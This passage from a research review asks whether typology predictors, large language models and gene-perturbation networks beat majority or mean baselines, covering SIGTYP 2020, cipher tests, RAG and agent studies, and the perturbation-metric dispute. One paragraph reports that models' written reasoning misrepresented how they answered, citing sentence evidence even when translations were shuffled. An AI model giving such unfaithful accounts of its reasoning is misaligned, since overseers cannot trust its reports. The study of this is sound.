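The baseline was right about object and verb order in only a quarter of these languages, so the test languages had a very different mix of orders from the training data. Any rule based only on training frequencies fails when label proportions change this way. NEMO could still predict the order from other features, because a language with postpositions probably puts the object before the verb, whichever order is most common in the training data.

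Some trained classifiers did follow the training frequencies. Panlingua's three versions did equally well on four of the Tucanoan languages but differed on the other four, whose hidden values included several for the order of subject, object and verb. The organisers report that the frequency version and the hybrid's classifiers were "swayed by the more frequent SVO languages in training" and got these values wrong, while the statistical version got them right by using nearby languages. Subject–object–verb is more common than SVO in WALS as a whole, so removing whole genera and their neighbours may have changed which value was the most common.

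In the last two rows of the table, NEMO's departures from the most common label hurt its results, but those rows cover only 16 languages in total, so they are weak evidence about those features.

Even with good inputs, seven of the twelve standard algorithms that Gutkin and Sproat tested scored below the majority baseline's 51% on the test data, and the worst scored 23%. All twelve, including decision trees and a small neural network, received the same inputs. Ridge regression scored highest, at 66%, followed by random forests (averages of many decision trees) at 62%.

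Some algorithms fell below the baseline partly because they had so many inputs. To predict the order of subject, object and verb, each algorithm received 4,111 numbers per language and had at most 1,125 training languages. Gutkin and Sproat suggest that ridge regression and random forests work better with sparse and overlapping inputs. Gutkin and Sproat also gave rare values extra weight in training, which may have pushed some of the weaker algorithms below the baseline. Adding synthetic examples of rare values didn't make their system more accurate than the best simple rule they had tried.

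### Rare values and hidden features

The SIGTYP scores are averages over about 180 features, and the majority baseline was right only about half the time, so the scores don't show how the systems did on very skewed features.

The organisers looked separately at the hardest features, whose values were the rarest in training. The top four systems got more than 65% of these right, and the rest got about 20%. A system that follows label frequency does worst on rare values, so these results, if sound, are the competition's best evidence that some systems had learned underlying structure.

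But the numbers look odd, because one of the five hardest features has an entry in only one test language. Each system should therefore score either 0% or 100% on that feature. If the average is 44%, the standard deviation should be about 50 points, but the organisers report 21. The figures probably measure something broader than the answers on that feature. The five features also have only 17 entries in total in the test data, so even correct figures would be rough.

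Gutkin and Sproat found a correlation of only 0.21 between the number of training examples of a feature and NEMO's accuracy on it. Jäger tested his method on 44,598 known entries, hiding a twentieth of them at a time. Accuracy was higher for features with many entries and for languages with many relatives. It was lower for features with many values or with values spread evenly across languages. Label frequency alone would produce that last result, since the most common value of an evenly divided feature is often wrong.

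Comparing results by the share of each language's features that the organisers hid gives better evidence of what the systems relied on. A system that uses implications between features should get worse as more are hidden, because it has fewer visible features to work from. Hiding more features shouldn't affect a system that doesn't use the visible ones, apart from differences in which features and languages are involved.

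For each system, the organisers calculated the correlation between the share of hidden features and accuracy across languages. It ranged from −0.23 for one of the NEMO systems to +0.31 for one of Panlingua's. They also found a correlation of −0.88 between these values and the systems' overall accuracy. The better a system was overall, the more its accuracy tended to drop when more features were hidden, which suggests that the best systems were ahead because of the visible features. But the individual correlations are weak. Even at −0.23, the share of hidden features accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between languages.

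Bjerva and colleagues' 2019 work on implications, which used a random split of WALS, had similarly found that predictions tended to improve when the model had more known features to use, although not in every feature category.

### Filling gaps is a different task

Researchers who want to complete a database usually need to fill gaps in languages that already have some entries. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026) tests this task, following a formulation from a 2024 article by Johannes Bjerva, one of the organisers of the SIGTYP competition. It hides 1,200 entries, sampled by type of feature and by how well-resourced the language is, and leaves 888,741 for training. The procedure doesn't remove a test language's relatives, or even its own other features, from the training data.

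Newer predictors that aren't large language models have also concentrated on filling gaps in the data. *data2lang2vec* (Amirzadeh, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from text, using a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, and tests on the kinds of features that are most likely to be missing. This is closer to what a database needs than hiding entries at random. But a predictor that does well on rarely recorded features might not do well on a family it has never seen, because it could be copying from related languages that would be missing from its training data in that case.

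## Do large language models beat the commonest value on languages they do not know?

Large language models clearly beat the majority baseline on languages they know well. In the most direct test so far on languages they don't recognise, two mid-sized open models didn't beat it, even when given sample text in the language.

Large language models have no clean split between training and test languages. Developers train them on text from much of the web, probably including WALS and Grambank, so researchers can't hold out a language family as SIGTYP 2020 did. They can instead test models on languages with little online text, or check whether a model recognises a language before asking about its grammar. They also have to determine whether a correct answer came from memory or from the evidence in the prompt.

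### Asking about a language by name

In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) turned all 192 WALS features into multiple-choice questions. For example, the question about the size of a language's consonant inventory has five options, from small to large. They asked three models each question for every language with an entry for that feature, and told the models to pick an option without explaining.

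| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.6% |
| Random guessing | 23.4% |

GPT-4o scored 17 points below the baseline, so departing from the most common value hurt its score far more than it helped. The models' scores suggest that they often don't know which value is common. Arčon and colleagues conclude instead that the models' knowledge reflects the dominant patterns across languages, but a model that relied on label frequency would have scored much higher.

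The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, because it takes the most common value from the same WALS entries it is scored on, while the models were given only a question and its options. The averages also give every feature equal weight, whether it has entries for five languages or 1,518.

These scores are also a poor guide to what models could do by late 2026. The models are old (OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024), and the ban on explanations ruled out written reasoning, which might have helped.

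In a varied sample of 100 languages, GPT-4o was right on about 70% of features for English and modern Hebrew, but on only 25% for Maricopa, a language of Arizona. Of eight predictors of GPT-4o's accuracy on a language, the size of the language's Wikipedia was the best and its family was the worst. This suggests that GPT-4o relied mostly on training text about each language and generalised little from related ones.

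### Filling single gaps with evidence from other languages

*Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* tested models on 1,200 hidden entries from URIEL+, a database that combines WALS, Grambank and other sources into 800 yes-or-no features for 4,555 languages. The database is missing 87% of its entries. Each prompt gave the language's name, family and region. Some versions added up to five of the language's other features, chosen because they correlate with the hidden one. Others also listed five related languages, five nearby ones, or both, with their values for the hidden feature where known.

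The table gives the scores, which the paper calls macro F1. The majority baseline scored 0.653.

| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, family and region | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.661 |
| The same, plus correlated features | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.719 |
| The same, plus correlated features and related languages | 0.782 | 0.835 | 0.851 |
| The same, plus correlated features and nearby languages | 0.788 | 0.893 | 0.900 |
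| All of these | 0.909 | 0.865 | 0.885 |

Without evidence from other features or languages, GPT-5.5 scored 0.008 above the baseline on 1,200 entries, a difference too small to mean much. On the one-third of languages with the fewest database entries, it scored 0.622, and the baseline scored 0.637. The other two models scored far lower.

The scores are probably F1 on "yes" alone, not macro F1. The paper gives the recall on each label for most of the methods, and nearly all of those figures fit this reading if about 30% of the correct answers are "yes". In that case, the majority baseline was about 81% accurate, compared with 72% for Gemma and 46% for Llama when they had only the name, family and region. Llama with all the evidence was about 94% accurate, so it beat the baseline on either measure. The paper doesn't give these recalls for GPT-5.5.

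Evidence from other languages made such a difference because the researchers hid single entries, not whole families. If they hid one value for a Bantu language, the prompt could still show the same value for its closest relatives. The prompt also included the nearest language with a "yes" and the nearest with a "no". A simple vote among the related languages scored 0.770, well above the majority baseline.

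The best model, Llama with all the evidence, did more than count votes. In about a tenth of the test cases, the vote among related languages and the vote among nearby languages gave different answers. Llama scored 0.893 on these cases, while the related languages' vote scored 0.538. It is less clear that this requires a language model. A random forest with much the same evidence scored 0.731, but its published recalls imply a score of about 0.84.

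Five students also answered 180 of the questions from the same prompts. Their majority vote scored 0.987, so the evidence in the prompt nearly always pointed to the right answer. Llama scored 0.915. The researchers read 60 of its explanations closely, and none used any fact about the language from outside the prompt. The study therefore shows that these models can weigh evidence from neighbouring languages well, but not how they would do on a family with no known values. According to the paper, the method can't be used where neighbours provide no evidence.

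### Working out grammar from sentence pairs

In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) tested whether models can infer a language's grammar from its sentences, as linguists do when they document a new language. They showed each model between 16 and 1,024 sentences in an unnamed language, each with an English translation, and asked for the value of one Grambank feature, such as whether numerals come before or after the noun.

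The main test has 4,084 questions, or items, covering 195 languages and 22 features that the researchers judged possible to infer from such sentences. The majority baseline answers each item with the feature's most common value among all Grambank languages and is right on 60.5% of them. The models tested were Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, whose weights are public, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Gemma, Qwen and Luna all did far better than the baseline. With 128 sentence pairs, Gemma got 80.7% of the items right and Qwen got 78.8%. But given only the language's name, they still scored about 75% and 73%. Luna scored 82.6% from the name alone, and adding text raised its score by at most about a point.

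The models probably used the text mainly to recognise the language. Given 16 sentence-translation pairs, Qwen correctly named 59% of the languages, Gemma 66% and Luna 80%. With up to 128 pairs, shuffling the translations changed Gemma's and Qwen's accuracy by at most 0.6 points. It should have lowered their accuracy if they had been working out the grammar by comparing sentences with their translations.

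The models' written reasoning was misleading about how they reached their answers. Most of the answers quoted sentences from the text as evidence, and did so just as often when the translations were shuffled. In one case, Gemma quoted words from an unrelated recipe as the translation of the English word "issues" into Mískito, a language of Central America. Its answer about Mískito plurals was still correct.

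Memory doesn't explain all of the results. On the languages that Gemma couldn't name from 16 pairs of text, 128 pairs raised its accuracy by 7.1 points over the name alone, a larger gain than on the languages it could name. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the text may still have revealed the language's family or region.

### Hiding the language with a cipher

To stop the models from recognising a language, the researchers replaced its letters with others. Shuffling the letters of the language's own alphabet wasn't enough, because 87% of the languages written in Latin script have a unique set of accented or special letters, and Qwen still recognised a few languages from these letters.

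The final cipher replaces letters and their accents separately, drawing the replacements from a pool shared by all languages. If "a" becomes "e", "á" might become "è". Vowels stay vowels and consonants stay consonants, so the text still looks like a natural language. After the researchers applied the cipher to 127 languages in Latin script, Gemma recognised none of them, Qwen at most one and Luna about five, all well-known European languages.

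With 128 pairs, the translations now helped. Removing the English sentences lowered Gemma's score by 4.3 points and shuffling them lowered it by 5.3, and Qwen's score fell by similar amounts. This looks like evidence that the models had begun to infer the grammar.

Overall, Gemma was right on about 64% of the enciphered items and Qwen on about 63%, only slightly more than the 61% that the majority baseline would get right. Always giving the English value for the feature would be right on 62%.

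### Copying the grammar of the known language

The researchers tested whether the models were following such a rule by replacing English with 14 other languages, including Japanese, Welsh, Swahili and Russian. The enciphered sentences stayed the same, so a model that analysed them should have given the same answers whatever language the translations were in.

The answers changed with the translations. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence. When the translations were in Japanese, Gemma classified 74% of the languages without verb-final order as verb-final, compared with 15% when it had no translations.

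Across all the languages used for translation, adding the translations made Gemma 20 points more likely to give the translation language's value, and Qwen 14 points more likely. The translations didn't make either model more likely to give the correct value once that effect was taken into account. The shift toward the translation language's value was strongest for word order and much weaker for features such as plural endings.

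For example, "three months" in Hausa, a major West African language, is "watanni uku", literally "months three". Given the Hausa in cipher, Qwen matched the words to the English ones in order, so it took the first word to mean "three" and wrongly concluded that numerals come before the noun.

Copying the translation language is a different error from choosing the most common value, but the two are easy to confuse. English has the same value as the other language on 62% of the items, so copying English often gives the right answer, and often the most common one too. Only items where the translation language's value, the most common value and the correct answer differ can separate the two errors. On the same question, using a translation language that shared the correct value raised accuracy as much when that value was not the most common as when it was. The models were therefore copying the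 translation language's grammar, not just giving common values more often.

Copying can also lower a model's accuracy. Compared with no translations, English translations raised Gemma's accuracy by 4.8 points, but translations into Turkish, Korean, Hindi and Japanese lowered both models' accuracy by 1.8 to 4.6 points. This is because fewer of the enciphered languages share the grammar of those four.

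### The 24 languages that no model recognised

A cipher makes any language unfamiliar, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with ordinary text. They used the 24 languages that none of the three models could reliably name, including Burushaski in Pakistan, Fur in Sudan and Xârâcùù in New Caledonia. They asked about every feature that had a recorded value in Grambank for these languages, 3,775 items in all.

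The majority baseline was right on 74.8% of these items. The other 952 are non-majority items, which the baseline always gets wrong. Given only the language's name, Gemma was right on 72.9% of all items and 41.0% of the non-majority ones. For Qwen the figures were 68.3% and 46.6%. From these percentages one can work out roughly how many answers each model gained and lost by departing from the commonest value:

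| | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-majority items it got right (gained) | 390 | 444 |
| Other items it got wrong (lost) | 461 | 688 |
| Difference from the majority baseline | −71 | −244 |

Both models found more than 40% of the uncommon values, so neither simply followed label frequency. However, each got more items with the most common value wrong than it got uncommon ones right. Gemma was about 2.5 times as likely to be right on an item with an uncommon value as to be wrong on an item with the most common value. It needed a ratio of about 3 to match the score from always predicting the most common value, because there are about three times as many items with that value. Gemma's deficit of two points on 24 languages is close to a tie, while Qwen's deficit of more than six points is a clear loss.

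Adding sentence pairs raised both models' overall accuracy to about the baseline, but never above it, and lowered their accuracy on the non-majority items. With 16 pairs, Gemma dropped from 41.0% to 36.7% on those items and Qwen from 46.6% to 35.5%, and longer texts didn't bring either model clearly above its score from the name alone.

With 16 pairs, Gemma therefore got about 350 answers right that the baseline got wrong, down from 390. Since its score was close to the baseline's, it must also have got about 350 wrong that the baseline got right, down from 461. By the same reasoning, Qwen gained and lost about 340. The text made both models give the most common value more often, which removed more errors than correct answers.

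Adding text did little to help the models tell which languages have an uncommon value. Peirce's score, proposed for tornado forecasts, can measure this if it is defined here as the share of non-majority items a model gets right minus the share of majority items it gets wrong. With text, Gemma's score went from 0.25 for the language's name alone to about 0.24, and Qwen's went from 0.22 to about 0.24.

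The wording of the prompt may explain part of the shift. When the researchers supplied text, they told the models to answer only from that text. If a model finds no sign of a feature in 16 sentences, "absent" is the natural answer, and it is also the most common value for most Grambank features. A model that followed this instruction would therefore look as if it were choosing answers by label frequency.

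### How far this result reaches

On better-known languages the models do beat the baseline, and by a wide margin. For languages in Latin script, the researchers give separate scores on the 22 selected features:

| | Recognised languages (112) | Unrecognised languages (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 60.3% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 4, ordinary text | 79.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6, ordinary text | 77.5% | 70.1% |
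| Gemma 4, enciphered text | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.6, enciphered text | 63.0% | 62.6% |

With ordinary text, both models beat the baseline by about two percentage points even on the unrecognised languages. The lead is only six to eight answers out of 318, but it shows that the result on all 195 features doesn't apply equally to every kind of feature.

Enciphering the unrecognised languages lowered accuracy by about eight points. The models had little to remember about these languages, so some of the drop must have a cause other than lost recall. The cipher may remove hints about a language's family or make the text harder to process. Either way, the enciphered scores could understate how well the models infer grammar.

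Some features also can't be inferred from the sentences. A model can't learn how a language forms yes-or-no questions from a text that contains none. The 22 selected features largely avoid this problem, but the test on the 24 languages covers all 195 features. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their accuracies as a lower limit on what a model could do with enough evidence, and suggest that linguists mark which features can be inferred from a given text.

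The results on the 24 languages come only from Gemma and Qwen, not from Luna, the strongest of the three models on the main test. The two open models ran with their extended reasoning mode switched off. In a check on the enciphered text, switching it on made the outputs 5 to 14 times longer but didn't raise accuracy. Neither that check nor the main results show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

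The 24 languages are also not unseen groups in the strict sense. Two of them, Brahui and Dandami Maria, belong to the Dravidian family, like Tamil and Telugu, which have tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text online. A model that identified the family could use information about Tamil and Telugu from its training data. It would have less information to use for a family with no well-known members.

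### Reading the grammar book

Linguists have written grammars of many languages that have little online text. A model that can consult a grammar doesn't need to infer the answer from sentences or remember it from training. *A RAG Approach for Typological Database Completion* (Hus and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this approach on five Asian and Pacific languages. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant pages to the prompt. Here the documents were mostly the grammars and articles that Grambank's contributors had used.

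The model came from OpenAI's GPT-4o family, so it was already old. The paper calls it GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o mini in another. It gave the recorded answer for 176 of 952 entries without any pages, and for 568 with the best number of pages for each language.

The paper doesn't compare this result with a majority baseline, but its table of errors allows a rough comparison. Always answering "absent" would give 495 correct answers, and the model with the pages got 73 more right. A true majority baseline, which picks the most common value for each feature separately, would probably get more than 495 right.

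The model's lead also depends on including the 239 entries that Grambank marks with a question mark because the sources are inconclusive. The model got 103 of these right, while always answering "absent" gets none. On the remaining 713 entries, the model got 465 right, while always answering "absent" got 495. The model missed 183 entries where "absent" was correct. In about half of these, it said the feature was present, and in nearly all the others it said it couldn't tell.

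For 604 entries, Grambank's contributors had noted the pages they used. The model got 402 of these entries right when the researchers gave it exactly those pages and 393 when the program chose the pages, so finding the right pages was not the main difficulty. A stronger model might read the pages better, and Hus and Anastasopoulos list newer models among their next steps.

In *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists*, Yang, Hammerly and colleagues (2026) used newer models and let them search more freely. Their program is an agent, meaning the model chooses what to look up next. It reads sections of a grammar, follows cross-references and searches the examples, for up to ten rounds per question. A final step checks the conclusion against the evidence.

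The researchers tested it on 25 languages from 14 families. One version of the agent could read the grammar's explanations, while another had only glossed examples, which are sentences with a translation and a label for each meaningful part, such as "plural" or "past". The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each value in proportion to how common it is, so common values count for more than in macro F1. The majority baseline scored 62.5.

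| | Glossed examples only | Grammar's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 54.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58.5 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.5 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 63.8 | 70.7 |

With the grammar's explanations, the three stronger models beat the baseline by about seven or eight points, but the two smallest still scored below it. With glossed examples alone, only Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 beat it, by two points or less. Glossed examples are easier to work from than the plain sentence pairs in the test by Zhang and colleagues, because a linguist has already divided the words and labelled the parts. The models gained much more from reading a linguist's conclusions than from inferring the rules from examples.

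The agent did no better with both the explanations and the examples than with the explanations alone. It also tended to score higher in the areas of grammar where the majority baseline scored higher. Yang and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that background knowledge still influenced the answers, although features with one very common value may be easier for any method.

Many of the mistakes came from applying Grambank's definitions wrongly. In Papuan Malay, the agent counted words for "already" and "not yet" as auxiliary verbs, although the grammar classifies them as adverbs. In Ik, a language of Uganda, it decided there was no past tense because no single marker is reserved for it, although Grambank's instructions don't require one. For Japhug, a language of China, the agent never found the answer to a question about nouns derived from verbs. The grammar covers them under "object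 participles", but the agent kept returning to the section on noun formation.

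## Does the same pattern appear in predicting the effects of gene changes?

Cell biologists have found much the same pattern in models that predict numbers instead of labels. When deep networks predict how a cell will respond to a change in a gene that was not altered in the training data, they are often no more accurate than a prediction that uses the average response to all the genes altered in training. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether the models or the scores are at fault.

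A cell makes RNA copies of its genes, and the number of copies shows how active each gene is. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, researchers use the CRISPR gene-editing system to switch one gene off, or turn it up, in a batch of cells. They then count the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each cell and average the counts across cells with the same alteration, which gives one list of numbers for each altered gene. No laboratory can test every gene in every type of cell, let alone every pair of genes, so a program that predicted these lists would save a lot of work.

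Here the mean baseline averages the lists for all the genes altered in training. It differs from predicting no change because altered cells, as a group, are different from untreated ones.

### Deep networks against an average

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with simple rules. Five were foundation models, which developers first train on RNA counts from millions of cells and then adapt to particular tasks. The developers of two, scGPT and scFoundation, say their models can predict the effects of altering genes. The researchers had to adapt the other three (scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) to the task. The other two models were CPA and GEARS. GEARS uses a database of gene functions to relate a new gene to familiar ones.

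No deep model consistently beat the mean baseline in the test on unseen genes. The test used three datasets, two from K562 leukaemia cells and one from RPE1 retina cells. The researchers measured the distance between the predicted and observed activity of the 1,000 most active genes. They left out CPA, which isn't designed for unseen genes, and scFoundation, which needs genes that were mostly missing from the data.

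Nor did any consistently beat a small linear model. It describes each measured gene i by ten numbers gᵢ and each altered gene j by ten numbers pⱼ, and predicts

activity of gene i after altering gene j = bᵢ + gᵢᵀ W pⱼ.

Here bᵢ is the training average for gene i, and W is a ten-by-ten table of weights that minimises the squared error on the training data, with a small penalty on large weights. If every weight is zero, the model is the mean baseline. The model can predict the effects of changing an unseen gene because the training data still include measurements of that gene's activity, which show how it rises and falls with that of other genes.

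Ahlmann-Eltze and his co-authors asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely. They also found that some earlier comparisons had used weak baselines. For example, the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation appears to have predicted no change for any unseen gene. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer also reported that a simple baseline beat the leading deep models.

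The same linear model did win consistently when the numbers pⱼ came from experiments on the other cell line. A gene that was new in one cell line (K562 or RPE1) had typically been altered in the other, so the model already had evidence about that gene. In the SIGTYP competition, known values from related languages helped in a similar way. The predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved more alike in the two cell lines. Pretraining on ordinary, unaltered cells added little.

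*Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) compares eleven methods, and its results fit the same pattern. A rule called Perturb Mean, which appears to average the effects of altering the same gene in other cell lines, produced the predictions that correlated best with the observed changes. Despite its name, this rule is not the mean baseline.

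In a separate test on pairs of genes, all seven deep models had larger errors than a method that added the effects of the two single alterations. For most measured genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave the same prediction whichever pair the researchers had altered, and the predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real responses. This resembles the way networks' predictions drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, although the study doesn't establish that the cause is the same.

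### A response that many alterations share

The average does well partly because different alterations often have similar effects. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with the mean baseline on ten datasets from five cell lines. The score was the correlation, across all measured genes, between predicted and observed changes from untreated cells. By this score, the mean baseline beat all three models on alterations to single unseen genes in every dataset. On only the 20 genes that changed most, the baseline still did as well as the models or better, except on data from one source, where scGPT did best.

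Some of the shared response is biological. Many alterations damage the chromosomes of RPE1 cells, and the cells stop dividing in response. In that dataset, 46% of altered cells were in the resting and growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of untreated cells. Some of the shared response also comes from which genes researchers choose to alter. If they alter only genes that help fold proteins, they should expect similar responses.

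Suppose the response to altering gene j is s + uⱼ, where s is the shared part and uⱼ is specific to that gene. If the two parts are unrelated and the changes average about zero across the measured genes, the mean baseline's correlation with the true response is roughly

|s| / √(|s|² + |uⱼ|²),

where the bars stand for the size of each part. If both are equally large, the correlation is 0.71, even though the prediction contains nothing about gene j. Viñas Torné and colleagues measured how closely individual responses point in the same direction as the average one, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction. The figure was 0.76 for the Adamson data, which other researchers had often used to test such models, and 0.32 for Replogle's K562 data. Across the ten datasets, it had a correlation of 0.95 with GEARS's score and 0.91 with scGPT's. How well a model scored therefore depended heavily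 on which dataset its developers had chosen.

The mean baseline is partly right about most genes because the average includes a real shared effect, whereas the majority baseline is wrong about every language with a rare value. A model that only ties with the mean baseline may have learned that altered cells tend to stop dividing, but its score doesn't show that it can predict how one gene's effects differ from another's. The shared effect also depends on which genes the researchers chose, so the average from one experiment may predict the next one poorly.

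The choice of data also matters when the outcomes are labels. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen predicted categories, such as whether a measured gene becomes more or less active. A majority vote for each gene was right 62% to 80% of the time on selected benchmark data but did far worse on the full data.

Viñas Torné and colleagues removed the shared part by measuring changes from the average altered cell instead of from untreated cells. All methods then scored low on unseen single genes, with scGPT marginally ahead. This score removes almost everything the mean baseline can predict, so beating that baseline is easy. The deep models' low scores are more informative, because they suggest that the models had learned little about individual genes.

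The models' predictions did contain some information about individual genes. The researchers also checked whether each predicted response was closer to the true response for that gene than to the responses for other genes. On average the models barely beat the mean baseline, but scGPT did clearly better on genes for the cell's protein-making machinery. It could also partly separate alterations that destabilise the chromosomes from those that don't, with an AUC of 0.73.

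### Can a score hide real skill?

Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, blamed the scores used to judge the models. Most of them work at Shift Bioscience, which promotes such models in a press release as a way to find drug targets. To estimate how well repeating the experiment would predict the original result, they randomly split the cells with the same gene change into two halves and used one half's average to predict the other's.

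On the Replogle data, where each half had only 32 cells, this "technical duplicate" had a larger squared error than the mean baseline, even though it is a real measurement of the right alteration. An average of 32 cells is noisy, and the total noise over 8,192 measured genes exceeds the response specific to the alteration, which may involve only a handful of genes. For one weak alteration, the two halves were almost uncorrelated across all genes but strongly correlated across the five genes that had really changed. *Needles in the Haystack*, apparently a later version of the same work, explains that the mean baseline predicts the vast majority of genes correctly but not the ones that matter.

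The duplicate's failure shows that a prediction can contain real information about a gene and still lose to the average, but not that the deep models have such information. The score also may not be wrong here, because a 32-cell measurement can be a worse estimate of overall gene activity than the average of many thousands of cells.

A little algebra shows when skill becomes visible. Write a model's prediction as the average plus a departure from it. Let k be the size of the departure relative to the true gene-specific response, and ρ the correlation between the two. Ignoring measurement noise, which is the same for both predictions,

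model's squared error / mean baseline's squared error = 1 − 2ρk + k².

The model has a lower error than the baseline only if k, the size of its predicted departure relative to the true response, is less than twice the correlation ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, a departure as large as the true response gives 1.6 times the baseline's error. The best departure is a fifth as large as the true response, and it reduces the error by only 4%.

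A classifier has to keep the majority label or replace it, but a numerical prediction can move a small distance from the baseline. Predictions that hardly vary may therefore be the right response to weak evidence, and don't by themselves show that a network has learned nothing. Squared error can make real skill look tiny, but a model with skill shouldn't do clearly worse than the baseline unless its predictions move too far away.

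### The reply with 14 datasets

In October 2025, Shift Bioscience published a broader study whose title states its conclusion, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. It tested 13 scores on 14 datasets, using positive and negative controls. A score can separate good models from useless ones only if the positive control does well on it and the negative control, such as the mean baseline, does badly.

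The positive control was new, and its name, "interpolated duplicate", suggests that it blends a duplicate with a less noisy prediction. Blending can reduce error. Suppose the mean baseline's squared error is 1 and the duplicate's is 1.5, leaving aside the noise in the test cells. A blend of 40% duplicate and 60% mean baseline has an error of 0.6² × 1 + 0.4² × 1.5 = 0.6, which is lower than either alone. *AmbiModBench* (2026) checks scores in a similar way, by mixing an average response with a real replicate in different proportions.

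The study also introduced the dynamic range fraction, which measures how well a score is calibrated with these controls. One natural way to calculate such a fraction is to divide the gap between the two controls by the gap between the negative control and a perfect score. If the mean baseline scores 0.90, the positive control 0.91 and a perfect prediction 1, the gap between the controls is only a tenth of the possible range, so a useful model would be hard to distinguish from the mean baseline.

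Squared error and the correlation of changes from untreated cells often did poorly on this check. Scores that give more weight to strongly changed genes, and scores based on rankings, did consistently well. On the well-calibrated scores, deep models beat the mean baseline, the linear baseline and a prediction of no change, and in some cases even the rule of adding two single effects.

### What the weighted scores reward

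The weighted squared error that Mejia and colleagues proposed is

Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²,

where yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the observed and predicted activity of gene i. The weight wᵢ is large if the alteration changed gene i much more than other alterations did. The weights therefore come from the correct answer, and a mistake about a gene that didn't change costs very little.

Suppose an alteration changes ten genes by one unit beyond the average response and leaves 990 others at the average. A model predicts half the change for all ten, but also wrongly predicts a half-unit change for 40 others:

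| | Mean baseline | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the ten changed genes | 10 | 2.5 |
| Squared error on the other genes | 0 | 10 |
| Total, all genes equal | 10 | 12.5 |
| Total, other genes weighted at 1% | 10 | 2.6 |

The weighted score makes the model look almost four times as good as the average, although 80% of the genes the model flags are false alarms. The list of flagged genes would still be useful to a biologist who can cheaply check 50 genes, but it would mislead one who wants to know whether a drug affects the rest of the cell.

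In the talk *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), two of the original critics, raise a related objection to scoring only the most changed genes, because this "lacks all negative examples". Weighting is milder because it keeps nearly all genes in the score. The critics had also tried scoring only the most changed genes in their own test on pairs of gene changes. The deep models still did worse than adding the effects of the single changes, so diluted signals can't explain all of the models' failures.

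Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, thinks the new scores are better at exposing models that always predict the average, but says they depend on which alterations serve as the reference. Including the test alterations leaks information into the score, while leaving them out makes the results depend on how the researchers split the data, so they are hard to compare between studies. He also worries that the scores move away from the models' intended use, simulating experiments nobody has done.

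Ranking-based scores are stronger evidence for the deep models than weighted scores, because they don't have to use weights taken from the answers. Together, the two kinds of score make it likely that some models' predictions contain information about individual genes. But a model can beat the mean baseline on these scores without its predictions being closer to the truth overall.

The earlier study by Mejia and colleagues also suggests that the skill is limited on unseen genes. GEARS struggled to beat the mean baseline on the Replogle data even with the new scores. Training it on the weighted error helped, but it overtook the baseline only on the 5% of alterations that changed the most genes. The improvement was much larger for pairs of genes, where the training data already included each gene in the pair.

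### Comparisons from 2026

The dispute has continued. An April 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concluded that "the jury is still out" and recommended choosing scores that suit the intended use.

*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 scores. Predicted and observed raw gene activity had a correlation above 0.95 for most datasets, mainly because most genes hardly change. Fine-tuned foundation models shrank their predicted changes towards the dataset's average. For scGPT, this got worse with more training, so stopping earlier might have helped.

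PerturbNet, a model that predicts a whole population of cells instead of one average, was the best at finding which genes change. On average, 56% of the 100 genes it ranked as most changed were correct, while most other methods couldn't reliably find the most changed genes in several datasets. Its developers' earlier paper, *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, reported that on one dataset the model beat the linear baseline from Ahlmann-Eltze's study.

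*The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much the choice of score matters. On 509 unseen genes in the Replogle K562 data, GEARS's predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with raw gene activity but only 0.076 with the changes from untreated cells. The mean baseline scored 0.267 on those changes.

*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (ICML 2026) argues that overall averages hide the deep models' successes. Across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the cases and did poorly on about 30%. On the cases where the baselines did poorly, scGPT, GEARS and a third model called PRESAGE beat them. The models identified which genes respond and in which direction, a skill that squared error can miss, but not how much the genes respond. The comparison somewhat favors the deep models, because selecting cases where one method does badly tends to make any other method look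 good.

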